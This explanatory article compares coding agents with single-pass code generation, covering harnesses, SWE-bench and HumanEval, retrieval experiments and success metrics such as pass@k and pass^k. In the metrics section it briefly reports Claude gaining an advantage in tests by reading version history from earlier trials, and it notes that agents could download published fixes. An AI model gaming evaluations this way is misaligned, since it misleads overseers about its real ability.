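# Comparing coding agents with single-pass code generation: tasks, metrics, cost and shared benchmarks

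## Single-pass generation, coding agents and the benchmarks used for each

In single-pass generation, a large language model (a program trained to continue text) receives a prompt and returns its code in one response, with no tools and no feedback from running the code. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as reading a file, editing it or running tests, and sees the result before choosing the next. Researchers and companies publish scores for both, usually as the share of a fixed set of programming tasks that a system solves. The two are seldom scored on the same tasks, and even when they are, the systems have usually had different information, different numbers of attempts and very different amounts of computation.

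Engineers call everything in an agent except the model its harness, or scaffold: the system prompt (standing instructions that go with every request), the tools, the code that decides what the model sees at each call, and the limits on steps or spending. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, but notes that in products such as Claude Code, "harness" means everything except the model. The broad sense suits comparisons better, since any of these parts can change a score. An evaluation harness is the separate infrastructure that hands out tasks and grades the answers.

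### One bug, three procedures

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra, has a function called `kernS` that turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that it crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Python stopped at the line `hit = kern in s` because the function had not given `kern` a value for this input. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the report as an example of a clear, fair task. The repair is short, but one tempting fix, setting `kern` to an empty string at the top of the function, introduces a new error. It gets past the failing line, but Python counts the empty string as part of every string, so `hit`, which records whether the text contains `kern`, is true even when there is nothing to find.

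In single-pass generation, a person or a search program must first put the relevant code into the prompt. This is easy here because the report includes an import line that names the module. The model takes the report and the file as input and returns a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. If the patch sets `kern` to an empty string, that patch is the final answer, and the model receives no feedback on what the change did.

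A fixed pipeline makes several model calls in a preset order, and the model does not choose the next step. The best-known example, *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), splits the work into locating the fault, writing a patch and validating it. The pipeline first gives the model only the tree of file names. The model ranks the suspicious files, and a text-similarity search adds others. The model then gets the headers of the classes and functions in those files, chooses which to read in full and picks the places to edit. Next it writes several candidate patches. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the reported failure, and the pipeline runs these on the unrepaired code to find one that does. For `kernS`, such a test would call the function on the reported text. The pipeline uses that test and the project's existing tests to rank the patches, and submits the top one.

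This procedure does run code, but it uses the results only to select among patches the model has already written. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a study of the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, describes Agentless as ten separate scripts with no feedback loop between them. If every candidate patch contains the empty-string mistake, no later step can fix it.

An agent can run code and use the output to decide what to do next. Ark, a small teaching agent from *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026), implements this loop in 18 lines of Python. The harness sends the model the task and a record of recent steps, and the model names one tool to use. The harness runs that tool, adds the output to the record and calls the model again, until the model chooses the action "finish" or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds. On the SymPy bug, an agent might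 search for the definition of `kernS`, open the file, run the reported line and see the crash. It might then set `kern` to an empty string and run the line again, which removes the original error. After printing `hit` and finding it true, it might move the faulty line to where `kern` always has a value, run the tests a last time and submit.

An agent does not have to use the loop this way. Valente ran Ark on ten small maintenance tasks, and in six of the runs Ark listed and read files, wrote a patch, applied it and ran tests, without revising the patch. A pipeline could do most of what an agent does in such a run.

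### Points on a range

The three procedures are better understood as points on a range than as separate categories. Rombaut sorts the 13 systems by who or what decides the next step. In Aider, a command-line assistant, the user picks the files and the model has no tools, but after each edit the harness runs checks and tests and sends any errors back to the model for another try. The model therefore gets feedback from execution without choosing any actions. AutoCodeRover has fixed phases, but the model picks its own searches within the search phase. In nine of the 13 systems, the model chooses the tools throughout. Eleven of the 13 combine more than one control structure, so a label such as "agent" or "pipeline" describes them only partly.

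Some harnesses go further and add a second loop around the agent's loop, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven systems. In OpenHands, for example, one feature has another model judge each finished run and either stop or prompt the agent again.

Reasoning models blur the line between single-pass generation and coding agents because they work through a problem at length before answering, all within one response. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the model Qwen3-32B had to write a function returning the two closest numbers in a list. Its 12-line answer followed 7,430 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) of reasoning, including 1,541 tokens of drafting code and 2,923 of revising it. The reasoning already contained the finished function, followed by another 211 tokens of checking. *DeepSeek-R1*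 (2025) reports that reflection and the exploration of alternative solutions increased during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

So a single response can hold a draft, a review and a rewrite, which is most of what the agent did with `kernS`. A reasoning model might well spot the empty-string problem by thinking about it. What it lacks is the run: it predicts what the code will do and has no way to find out that the prediction is wrong. (The hidden working also costs money, so "one response" says little about price.)

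Some reasoning models also run code before they answer. According to OpenAI's report *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company trained its o1 model to write and execute code so that it improves its solutions "over the course of a single sample". The later o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs with those of its faster solution before answering. A results table may list this as one sample from a model, but by the definitions above it is a coding agent, because the model saw the output of running code before it answered. To tell which procedure a score belongs to, one therefore has to know whether any code ran and whether the model saw the result in time to act on it, as well as how many responses were generated.

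### How the benchmarks are built

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each prompt contains the first line of a function, which gives its name and arguments, and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, often with worked examples. One problem asks for a function `incr_list` that returns a list "with elements incremented by 1". The model writes the body. The grader then runs the function in an isolated sandbox against unit tests, small programs that check the output for particular inputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the answer must pass them all. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on much of GitHub, a public host for source code that contains many solutions to existing contest problems. They graded by running the code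 because correct programs can look quite different from one another, which makes similarity to a reference solution a poor measure of correctness.

They also acknowledged that the format leaves out the trial and error and bug fixing involved in practical programming. They approximated this process by drawing many samples from the model and keeping one that passes the tests. The comparison with agents still centres on this substitution of many fresh attempts for one revised attempt.

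SWE-bench takes its tasks from real repositories, the complete file collections of software projects. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected accepted pull requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests before and after each change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing and the software installed and ran without errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

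The system receives the issue text and the whole codebase from before the change, and must return a patch. The codebase averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The human solutions edit 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is finding where to edit. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, which the system does not see while it works. Fail-to-pass tests check that the patch resolves the issue; for `kernS`, the added test asserts that the reported text yields the right expression. Pass-to-pass tests check that the patch has not broken existing behavior. A task counts as resolved only if all the tests in both groups pass.

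SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the creators of SWE-bench. OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and excluded any task that scored 2 or higher on either scale or had another major flaw. It then included as many of the remaining tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, and chose the rest of the 500 at random. Some tasks still had defects after this screening, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains why the company dropped the benchmark.

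### Why the scores ended up apart

A HumanEval problem fits in a short prompt and leaves nothing to look up, so a single response was the natural way to attempt it. A SWE-bench repository is too large for a prompt of ordinary size, so the model can read only a selection of its contents. Jimenez and colleagues first used a keyword search to fetch files that shared words with the issue, and the model then wrote a patch in one response, so the first SWE-bench scores were single-pass scores. Jimenez and colleagues hoped that the benchmark would be a "level playing field" for retrieval, long-context models and agents.

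Agents then became the main systems tested on SWE-bench. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave a model commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and let it run programs. By August 2024, OpenAI described SWE-bench as a test in which agents receive a repository. Researchers still used short-function benchmarks to evaluate single responses. Huang and colleagues, for example, used HumanEval Pro, a harder benchmark derived from HumanEval, in 2026.

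This division is only a convention. The SWE-bench grader needs only a patch, regardless of how a system produced it. Yang and colleagues also ran their agent on HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging problems. OpenAI tested its o1-preview model on SWE-bench Verified with the Agentless pipeline because it had not trained that model to use code execution or file-editing tools. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a simplified version of the same pipeline. Such crossovers allow direct comparison, but they are exceptions, and most change several things at once.

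### Three questions behind one comparison

To test whether feedback from running code helps, an experimenter needs to give an agent and a single-pass generator the same model, tasks, starting information and budget, and return the results of running code only to the agent. Neither comparison in Yang and colleagues' study isolates the effect of that feedback. They compared their agent with the keyword-search baseline using the same models, but the agent could also search the repository and make many more calls. The gap therefore combines the effects of better access to the code, more computation and execution feedback. Their other baseline was an agent with only a plain Linux command line. It could also run code, so this comparison measures the design of the tools, which was the purpose of the study.

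A buyer, by contrast, wants to know which system to use. The systems may differ in both model and harness, because buyers get the two together, and forcing both products to use one model would spoil the comparison. Hugging Face describes products such as Claude Code and Codex as a specific harness on a specific model, designed together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats an agent's score as a measurement of the harness and model combined. The tasks should resemble the buyer's own work, and each system should submit the same number of answers, be graded to the same standard, and have the same limits on money and time.

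The third question is which model is better, and answering it requires keeping the harness, tools, prompts and limits fixed while the model changes. On the SWE-bench website, the full leaderboard for Verified accepts arbitrary systems, and a separate "Bash Only" comparison is for language models themselves. A shared harness can still favor some models over others. Yang and colleagues developed their tools for GPT-4 Turbo before trying them with Claude 3 Opus. Valente found that two smaller open models had trouble following Ark's required response format, which reflects the format as much as their ability to program. If OpenAI had put o1-preview into a tool-using agent to keep the harness uniform, it would have tested the model on skills it had never trained it in. A ranking of models in one harness could therefore change in another.

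Many published comparisons hold none of these sets of factors equal. Rombaut points to an earlier study of agent behaviour that compared OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Prometheus running DeepSeek-V3. The result could help a buyer choosing between those two packages, but it cannot show whether the harness or the model caused the difference.

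## What each system is given to work with

In 2024 Yang and colleagues compared SWE-agent with the single-pass baseline that Jimenez and colleagues had built for SWE-bench. With GPT-4 Turbo as the model in both, the baseline resolved 1.31% of the tasks and the agent 12.47%. Those scores are now out of date. GPT-5 solves over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, according to *ORACLE-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is still worth examining in detail because the two systems differed in nearly every way that such systems can.

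| System | Model | SWE-bench: resolved | Cost per task | SWE-bench Lite: resolved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one response | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | $0.13 | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Retrieval, one response | Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | $0.25 | 4.33% | $0.25 |
| Agent with plain command line | GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.47% | $1.59 | 18.00% | $1.67 |
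| SWE-agent | Claude 3 Opus | 10.46% | $2.59 | 13.00% | $2.18 |

SWE-bench Lite is a subset of SWE-bench containing 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained. The costs are average charges for the model. SWE-agent's average covers only the tasks it resolved, so it excludes failed runs, which tended to cost more.

The baseline ranked the repository's files with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It then put as many of the top files into the prompt as a token limit allowed. SWE-agent chose its own search terms, could search again after reading what it found, and could continue until it had spent $4 on a task. The two systems therefore differed in spending as well as in retrieval, interaction and execution. On the full benchmark, the agent's successes cost ten to twelve times as much as the baseline's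 attempts.

The two systems also submitted their answers in different forms. The baseline had to write a patch file that the Unix program `patch` would accept. GPT-4 Turbo managed this on 26.9% of the tasks and Claude 3 Opus on 46.6%, so more than half of each model's attempts failed before any test ran. SWE-agent edited the files in place, and the harness derived the patch from the final state of the repository. With GPT-4 Turbo, at least one edit failed the syntax check in 51.7% of runs, but the agent saw the rejection and could try again. Its prompt also included a worked demonstration, and removing it lowered the score on SWE-bench Lite from 18.0% to 16.3%. The published figures don't divide the eleven-point gap among all these causes.

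### Finding the fault and fixing it

Repairing a bug in a large codebase requires finding the lines that need to change and writing a change that works. Even a model that writes code well can hardly repair a file it never sees. In the single-pass baseline, a search program called BM25 did most of the finding, and did it badly. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, almost half of the tasks had none of the files that the human solution edited among those BM25 fetched. At 13,000 tokens, the limit at which Claude 2 scored best, BM25 fetched at least one of those files in only 35% of tasks.

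Retrieving more files finds more of the needed ones, but it also returns many that are not needed. *SWE-Tester* (2026) measures this on a benchmark in which models write tests that reproduce reported bugs. Retrieving only the file that BM25 ranked highest gave a recall, the share of needed files returned, of 43.6%. Retrieving the top 30 files raised recall to 87.7%, but only 3.4% of the returned files were needed. Extra recall did not help Claude 2 on SWE-bench, where its score fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens of retrieved code to 1.22% with 50,000.

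Jimenez and colleagues also ran the baseline without search. In this "oracle" setting, the prompt contained exactly the files that the human solution edited, and Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks. It resolved 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side. Claude 3 Opus resolved 9.39% with this shorter prompt, compared with 3.79% with BM25 retrieval. SWE-agent resolved 10.46% with the same model.

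For Claude 3 Opus, knowing where to edit helped almost as much as everything that SWE-agent added. This does not establish that the agent's advantage was nearly all search. The single response was told where to edit, while the agent had to find out, so the agent may have lost tasks during the search and made up for them by running code. The pattern also does not hold across models, since the same cut-down prompt raised GPT-4 only from 1.3% to 3.4%, far short of SWE-agent's 12.47% with GPT-4 Turbo.

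A prompt that includes the correct files tests patch writing, while a system that starts from the repository alone also has to search for the relevant code. Both are worth measuring, but their scores are not directly comparable. Besides showing where to edit, the correct files reveal how many files one accepted solution changed, though another solution might have changed different ones. They can also omit code that the model needs to read but not edit, as Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge.

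Agents also do better when they are told where to make the change. Li and colleagues tested SWE-agent with several models on 1,243 tasks from three benchmarks, giving it one correct piece of information at a time. Its success rate on bug fixes was 23.2% without help and 37.1% when the prompt named the files, functions and lines that the human solution changed. When they asked agents to find these locations themselves, the answers covered 74.9% of the correct files but only 48.2% of the correct lines. An experimenter who gives the correct files only to the single-pass system therefore withholds information the agent could have used.

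### A whole repository in one prompt

Some models now accept prompts of a million tokens or more, which might make the search for relevant code unnecessary. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accepts up to two million tokens. The abstract reports a 38% solve rate "without any scaffolding or tools", against 32% for carefully tuned agent harnesses, but both figures are somewhat misleading.

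The system behind the 38% result used a prompt of up to two million tokens. Only 21.2% of the tasks fit within that limit unmodified. Removing comments, documentation strings, tests and files in other languages raised the share to 85.0%. For the remaining tasks, the model ranked files and folders by looking at the directory tree, and the system added files from the top of that list until the prompt was full. This kept the needed files in 98.8% of cases. The system then generated eight patches per task, ran tests on them as Agentless does, and chose one by majority vote. Like Agentless, it is a fixed pipeline, but with a very long prompt.

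The 32% is the score of Agentless after Jiang and colleagues adapted it to Gemini. Without the adaptation it scored 11.0%. The only real agent they ran with this model, the CodeAct agent from OpenHands, scored 18.8%. The main result therefore compares two pipelines with the same model and the same number of candidate patches. This is a fairly well-controlled test of two ways to supply code, and the long prompt scored higher. But it is weak evidence about agents, because nobody had adapted CodeAct to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Jiang and colleagues attribute CodeAct's low score to poor transfer between models.

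With other models the order changes. They cite a published 58.0% for CodeAct with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their own two-stage system, in which Gemini picked six files and Claude wrote the patch, reached 48.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the long prompt scored 50.8%, Agentless 47.8% and CodeAct 46.4%. Jiang and colleagues also tried the long prompt without any tests to filter the patches, on a random 100 tasks, and this is the nearest they come to a true single response. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 51%. (The long prompt was not a cheap option: they put the average cost at $2.60 per task, against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.)

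Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, used much shorter prompts and got a very different result. They filled each prompt with 64,000 tokens of code ranked by BM25 and made sure it included every file edited in the human solution. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% in a single response and GPT-5-nano solved none. As an agent with only a command line, GPT-5-nano solved 31% of the same tasks. The agents' accumulated conversations mostly stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and Raju and colleagues conclude that agents succeed by splitting the work into short pieces, so they never have to reason over a long context.

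*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) gave the model the code to be edited, so no search was needed, and varied how much of the surrounding code it saw. The 70 tasks were all those in SWE-bench Verified whose human solution edits at least two files, except one whose reference patch failed in its own test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without running any code. The first prompt contained the complete files. The second contained the code to be edited in full and an outline of classes and function signatures for the rest of each file. The third contained the code to be edited without the rest of the file.

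| What the prompt held | Solved | Average tokens of code | Tokens of code per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete files | 19 of 70 | 25,426 | 93,700 |
| Edited code with outlines of the rest | 23 of 70 | 8,629 | 26,300 |
| Edited code only | 25 of 70 | 6,876 | 19,300 |

Sam-Bodden had predicted that the outlines would help, but they did not. The differences in the solved column are too small to rank the three prompts. Complete files and edited code alone gave different outcomes on eight tasks, with the edited code ahead on seven, and a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 7% of the time. A second, identical run of the edited-code prompt solved 23 tasks instead of 25. The shorter prompts also contained a hint, because showing only the code to be edited reveals where the edit belongs. The experiment does show that including the rest of the files used three to four times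 as many tokens with no measurable gain.

In a separate test, the same model answered 27 of 45 questions about the behavior of a class when it could read the source code, but only 4 when it read a prose summary instead. A summary by a much stronger model did no better than one by a small model.

### Why the three results can all be right

The studies seem to disagree about whether a model can handle a long context in a single response, but they used different models and asked for different kinds of answer. GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-Coder-30B are small models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was a leading one in its time. Jiang and colleagues instructed the model to restate the relevant code and reason in steps before writing the patch. Without the instruction to reason in steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the 100 tasks fell from 32% to 9%, close to Qwen's 7%.

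The answer format probably explains part of the zero result. Raju and colleagues describe patches that had impossible line numbers in their headers or tried to change files that did not exist. Jiang and colleagues, like Sam-Bodden, used a search-and-replace format, in which the model quotes the old code and gives the new, so there are no line numbers to get wrong. In Sam-Bodden's early trials, patches in the ordinary format failed to apply in seven of nine attempts. Raju and colleagues attribute the failures to a limit on reasoning over long contexts. They may be right, but they did not test another format, and their agent did not have to write a patch by hand.

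The evidence consistently shows that surplus code is at best useless and often harmful. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of the 100 tasks when Jiang and colleagues removed comments and documentation strings, against 27% when they left them in. In prompts of a million tokens, it solved 32% when the files to edit were at the start and 26% when they were at the end. A strong model can therefore do the search inside one enormous prompt, but this costs more and lowers accuracy. A weak model may fail entirely. The size of the loss is unclear, because Jiang and colleagues measured 51% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Raju and colleagues cite a similar long-context benchmark on which it solved only 22%.

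None of this makes search the whole of an agent's advantage. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, ran one benchmark both ways, with 102 tasks that ask for faster or leaner code in three Python libraries. Six models answered in a single response with the correct files in the prompt, and between 18.6% and 79.4% of their patches passed the correctness tests. Three of the models also worked as agents. They received only the task description and had up to 50 steps, and 84.3% to 94.1% of their patches passed. The agents began with less information about the code and did better, so something other than search must have helped. (The description named the function to optimize, so there was little to find anyway.)

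However, the correctness tests here only check that an optimization has not broken anything, so a minor edit passes them easily. The agents gained less on the actual goal of improving running time. Between 14.7% and 17.6% of their patches changed the running time by more than measurement noise, compared with at most 12.7% for single responses given the correct files. The human solutions did so on 93.1% of tasks.

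### Seven inputs to equalize

| Input | Which side it usually favors | How to equalize it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem description | The agent, if the text is vague, because it can look for the missing detail | Use the same text for both, and state in it every behavior that the hidden tests check |
| Code context | The agent, if a keyword search fills the other prompt | Start both from the same repository and allow the single-pass system a good search step, or give both the same files |
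| Location of the fault | Single-pass generation, if only its prompt holds the correct files | Tell both or neither |
| Visible tests | The agent, which can run them | Give both the tests and their output on the unrepaired code, or hide the tests from both |
| Working environment | The agent, if the software runs; neither, if it does not | Build one container per task, and check it with the human solution |
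| Network access | The agent | Cut the container off from the internet |
| Output format | The agent, which can correct a malformed edit | Let a program build the patch, and count failures to apply separately |

Both systems usually receive the same issue text, but that text is often vague, while the tests used to check the fix are strict. Li and colleagues found that giving an agent the hidden tests for the reported problem helped it most, raising success on bug fixes from 23.2% to 67.3%. When they replaced the test code with a description in words of what the fix had to do, the benefit shrank by only 4%. So most of the benefit came from a better statement of the task, which can be added to a single-pass prompt as easily as to an agent's.

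Visible tests are harder to equalize because an agent can do more with them. Including the tests' output on the unrepaired code in the single-pass prompt removes part of the imbalance. An error trace, the list of function calls that led to a crash, is text that can go in the prompt no matter who ran the program. Li and colleagues raised success on bug fixes by 16.6 points with such traces and the code around each call, although in many tasks the original error gave no usable trace and they had to record the calls with a special tool. The project's existing tests added 6.0 points. Agents also write their own tests, which *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) studies in 3,000 runs. These tests don't need to be equalized because they are part of the agent's work.

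A prompt cannot contain the result of running a patch that the model has not yet written. An agent can get this feedback by running the patch, and researchers remove it when they take away the agent's ability to execute code.

An agent can get feedback from the software only if the software runs. When Li and colleagues asked agents to reproduce a reported problem, 11.5% of the attempts failed because the agent did not know how to run the project. Single-pass generation does not involve running the software, so a poor environment lowers only the agent's score, for reasons unrelated to repairing code. Sarıkayak and colleagues gave their agents a container with the software and its dependencies already installed. Sam-Bodden checked each container with the human solution, which catches tasks that no system could pass.

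With network access, an agent can read documentation, but it can also download the published fix. Jiang and colleagues disabled web browsing for CodeAct, and Sarıkayak and colleagues disabled their agent's built-in web search. Without a search tool, an agent can still get online if it has a command line and its container can reach the internet. Working offline probably does little to hinder an agent that isn't looking for the published fix. In the human solutions that Li and colleagues analyzed, about 82% of function calls, excluding those built into the language, were to code within the repository, and 18% were to outside libraries.

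Experimenters overlook the required output format more easily than any other input, and no single format suits every model. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) reports that search-and-replace worked best overall for larger models, partly because it needs no line numbers, while smaller open models struggled with every format. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that a format like the standard patch, with unchanged lines mixed in with the changes, was clearly less accurate than quoting a block and rewriting it. A model that writes complete files avoids the problem of applying an edit but has to copy everything it does not change. Claude 2 scored 2.2% on SWE-bench when it rewrote whole files and 4.8% when it wrote patches. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026) reports the opposite for models trained on apps written in the Dart language, where the model trained to produce edits did much worse than the one that wrote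 the file directly.

Forcing one format on every system would therefore favor whichever model handles it well. It seems fairer to let each system use the format that suits it and have a program turn the answer into a patch. Sam-Bodden did this, and when an edit did not match the file, also told the model which edit had failed and allowed up to two more tries. Between 11 and 24 of the 70 tasks needed a retry, depending on the prompt. Retries give the single-pass system more than one response, so a comparison that allows them has to count the extra calls. They are not execution feedback, because the model did not learn from them whether its code worked.

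## How success is counted when systems make different numbers of attempts

Even when two systems receive the same inputs, their scores are not comparable if one may submit ten answers per task and the other only one. Researchers who test single-pass generation on short functions often allow many answers per task, because each costs little to generate. On repository benchmarks, an agent usually submits one patch. Both results are reported as a percentage of tasks solved, but the percentages can measure different things.

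### Four metrics

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved by one submitted answer. On repository benchmarks, it is usually called the resolution rate. Experimenters can estimate it by running a system n times on each task, counting the successes c, and averaging c/n over the tasks.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent answers passes the hidden tests. One could generate k answers per task and count the tasks with a success, but Chen and colleagues warn that this estimate can have high variance. They generated 200 answers per task instead, and used all of them in the formula

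pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, comes out too low on average. Suppose a system solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@3 is 87.5%, and an experimenter runs it three times. Over many such experiments the shortcut averages 75%, while the formula averages 87.5%.

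Pass^k is the probability that all k independent answers pass. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, proposed it with the estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

the share of groups of k that contain only successes. They associate pass@k with discovering a solution and pass^k with reliability. With GPT-4o, their agent completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all of eight tries. If every task had had a 61% chance, eight successes in a row would have happened about 2% of the time, so the agent must have solved some tasks almost always and others seldom. For the same reason, nobody can work out pass^k from an average pass@1. Anthropic illustrates the metric with an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs and so passes three in a row 42% of the time, which holds only if every task has the same 75% chance.

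The fourth metric is best-of-n with a selection step. The system generates several candidates and submits one of them without seeing the hidden tests. Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*, give a formula for it. They generate a pool of n answers, rank them with the selector, and calculate how often the top-ranked answer in a group of k is correct:

best-of-k = [C(n−1, k−1) × pass₁ + C(n−2, k−1) × pass₂ + …] / C(n, k).

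Here passᵢ is 1 if the answer ranked i is correct and 0 otherwise, and C(n−i, k−1) is the number of groups in which that answer ranks highest. A selector that picks at random scores pass@1 on average, and one that always finds a correct answer when there is one scores pass@k. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the answer with the highest total log-probability, which is the log of the probability the model assigns to the whole text, did slightly worse than picking at random.

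| Metric | Estimate for one task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | c/n | How often does one submitted answer work? |
| Pass@k | 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) | How often is there a correct answer among k? |
| Pass^k | C(c, k)/C(n, k) | How often do k answers in a row all work? |
| Best-of-k with selection | Share of groups of k whose top-ranked answer is correct | How often does the system's own choice from k candidates work? |

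The estimates for repeated runs assume that the runs are independent. Anthropic found that this was not true in some of its internal tests, where Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. Runs are also not independent when a memory shortage makes several of them fail together.

### Two systems with the same pass@1

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. System A solves each with probability 0.5. System B always solves one and never solves the other.

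| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@3 | 87.5% | 50% |
| Pass^3 | 12.5% | 50% |

System A fails three times in a row with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so it succeeds at least once in the other 87.5% of cases. The probability that it succeeds all three times is also 12.5%. For system B, both rates stay the same regardless of the number of attempts.

Which system is better depends on how it will be used. If answers can be checked reliably, A is better, because a few more attempts would solve nearly every task. Someone who wants to leave the system unattended may prefer B, after learning which kind of task to give it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about accuracy scores and proposes a measure of the difference, called outcome consistency. For a task with success rate p it is (2p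 − 1)², which gives 0 for system A and 1 for system B. When p is estimated from five runs per task, as in the paper's experiments, A would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure. A system that fails every task also gets a perfect 1, so the measure is of little use without the success rate.

Real agents fall between A and B. *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in software products rather than coding, reports a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8% for Kimi-K3, and 83.0% and 57.6% for GPT-5.5. The difference between the two metrics is the share of tasks that a model solved in some of its three runs but not all, which is over a quarter for both models.

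An experimenter can also raise a system's pass@1 or pass@100 score by changing its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. For one small model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where varied answers help because only one of the 100 has to be right. A model tuned for one metric is therefore at a disadvantage on the other.

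### Who chooses the winning answer

If an agent works through ten versions of a patch for the `kernS` bug and submits the last, the result is a pass@1 score because the grader receives only one patch. If a model instead generates ten single-pass responses, of which nine contain the empty-string mistake and one is correct, the task counts as solved under pass@10. A developer who received those ten patches would still have to work out which one to use. The experimenter knows which is correct only because the hidden tests ran on all ten.

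Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of picking the best sample with "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests", and they measured how much the oracle contributes. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the hidden tests to pick a sample, but 44.5% when they picked the one with the highest average log-probability. Selecting without the tests therefore gained only about seven percentage points, compared with about 40 for the oracle.

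The method of selecting an answer can reverse a conclusion. Hassid and colleagues compared small and large Code Llama models on short Python tasks, letting the small ones generate more answers within the same computing budget. The small models scored up to 15 points higher when the benchmark's tests were used to select among the answers. But when the answers were ranked by likelihood instead, the smallest model's top-ranked answer scored lower than a single answer from a larger model that always took its most likely next token.

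Pass@k can also favor the agent by allowing it more computation. If both sides report pass@10, the single-pass system has made ten model calls, while the agent has made ten complete runs, each with many calls. Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) object to pass@k for this reason in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* Comparing the agent's pass@1 with the single-pass system's pass@10 instead gives the single-pass system too many submissions.

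### Counting submissions and samples separately

One remedy is to allow each system a single submission. The single-pass system may generate many responses, but it must choose among them using information also available to the agent, such as visible tests. Chen and colleagues tried this on APPS, a set of contest-style problems whose descriptions include three worked examples. They drew 1,000 samples per problem, kept those that passed the three examples, and calculated pass@1 on the remaining samples. On the introductory problems this gave 22.8%, compared with 4.1% for an unfiltered sample and 25.0% for pass@1000. Filtering on the worked examples thus gave most of the improvement that selecting with the hidden tests would have given, although weaker visible tests would let more wrong programs through.

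When each system makes one submission, neither gets help from the grader, but one may still have done a hundred times as much work. The n@k solve rate accounts for both the number of submissions and the number of samples. It is the probability that at least one of n submissions is correct when the system chooses them from k samples it has generated. Zheng and colleagues use this measure, as does *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), and both take it from work on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. The measure suits contests because, as *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains, they grade programs on hidden tests and penalize incorrect submissions, so contestants cannot simply submit everything they write.

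Zheng and colleagues estimate n@k for a task from a pool of N programs, of which f pass the visible tests and c of those are correct:

n@k = 1 − Σᵢ [C(f, i) × C(N−f, k−i) / C(N, k)] × [C(f−c, m) / C(f, m)], where m = min(i, n).

The sum runs over i, the number of programs in a random group of k that pass the visible tests. The first bracket is the probability of getting that number. The second bracket is the probability that all m submitted programs are wrong. If no program in the group passes the visible tests, the system submits nothing and the task counts as failed.

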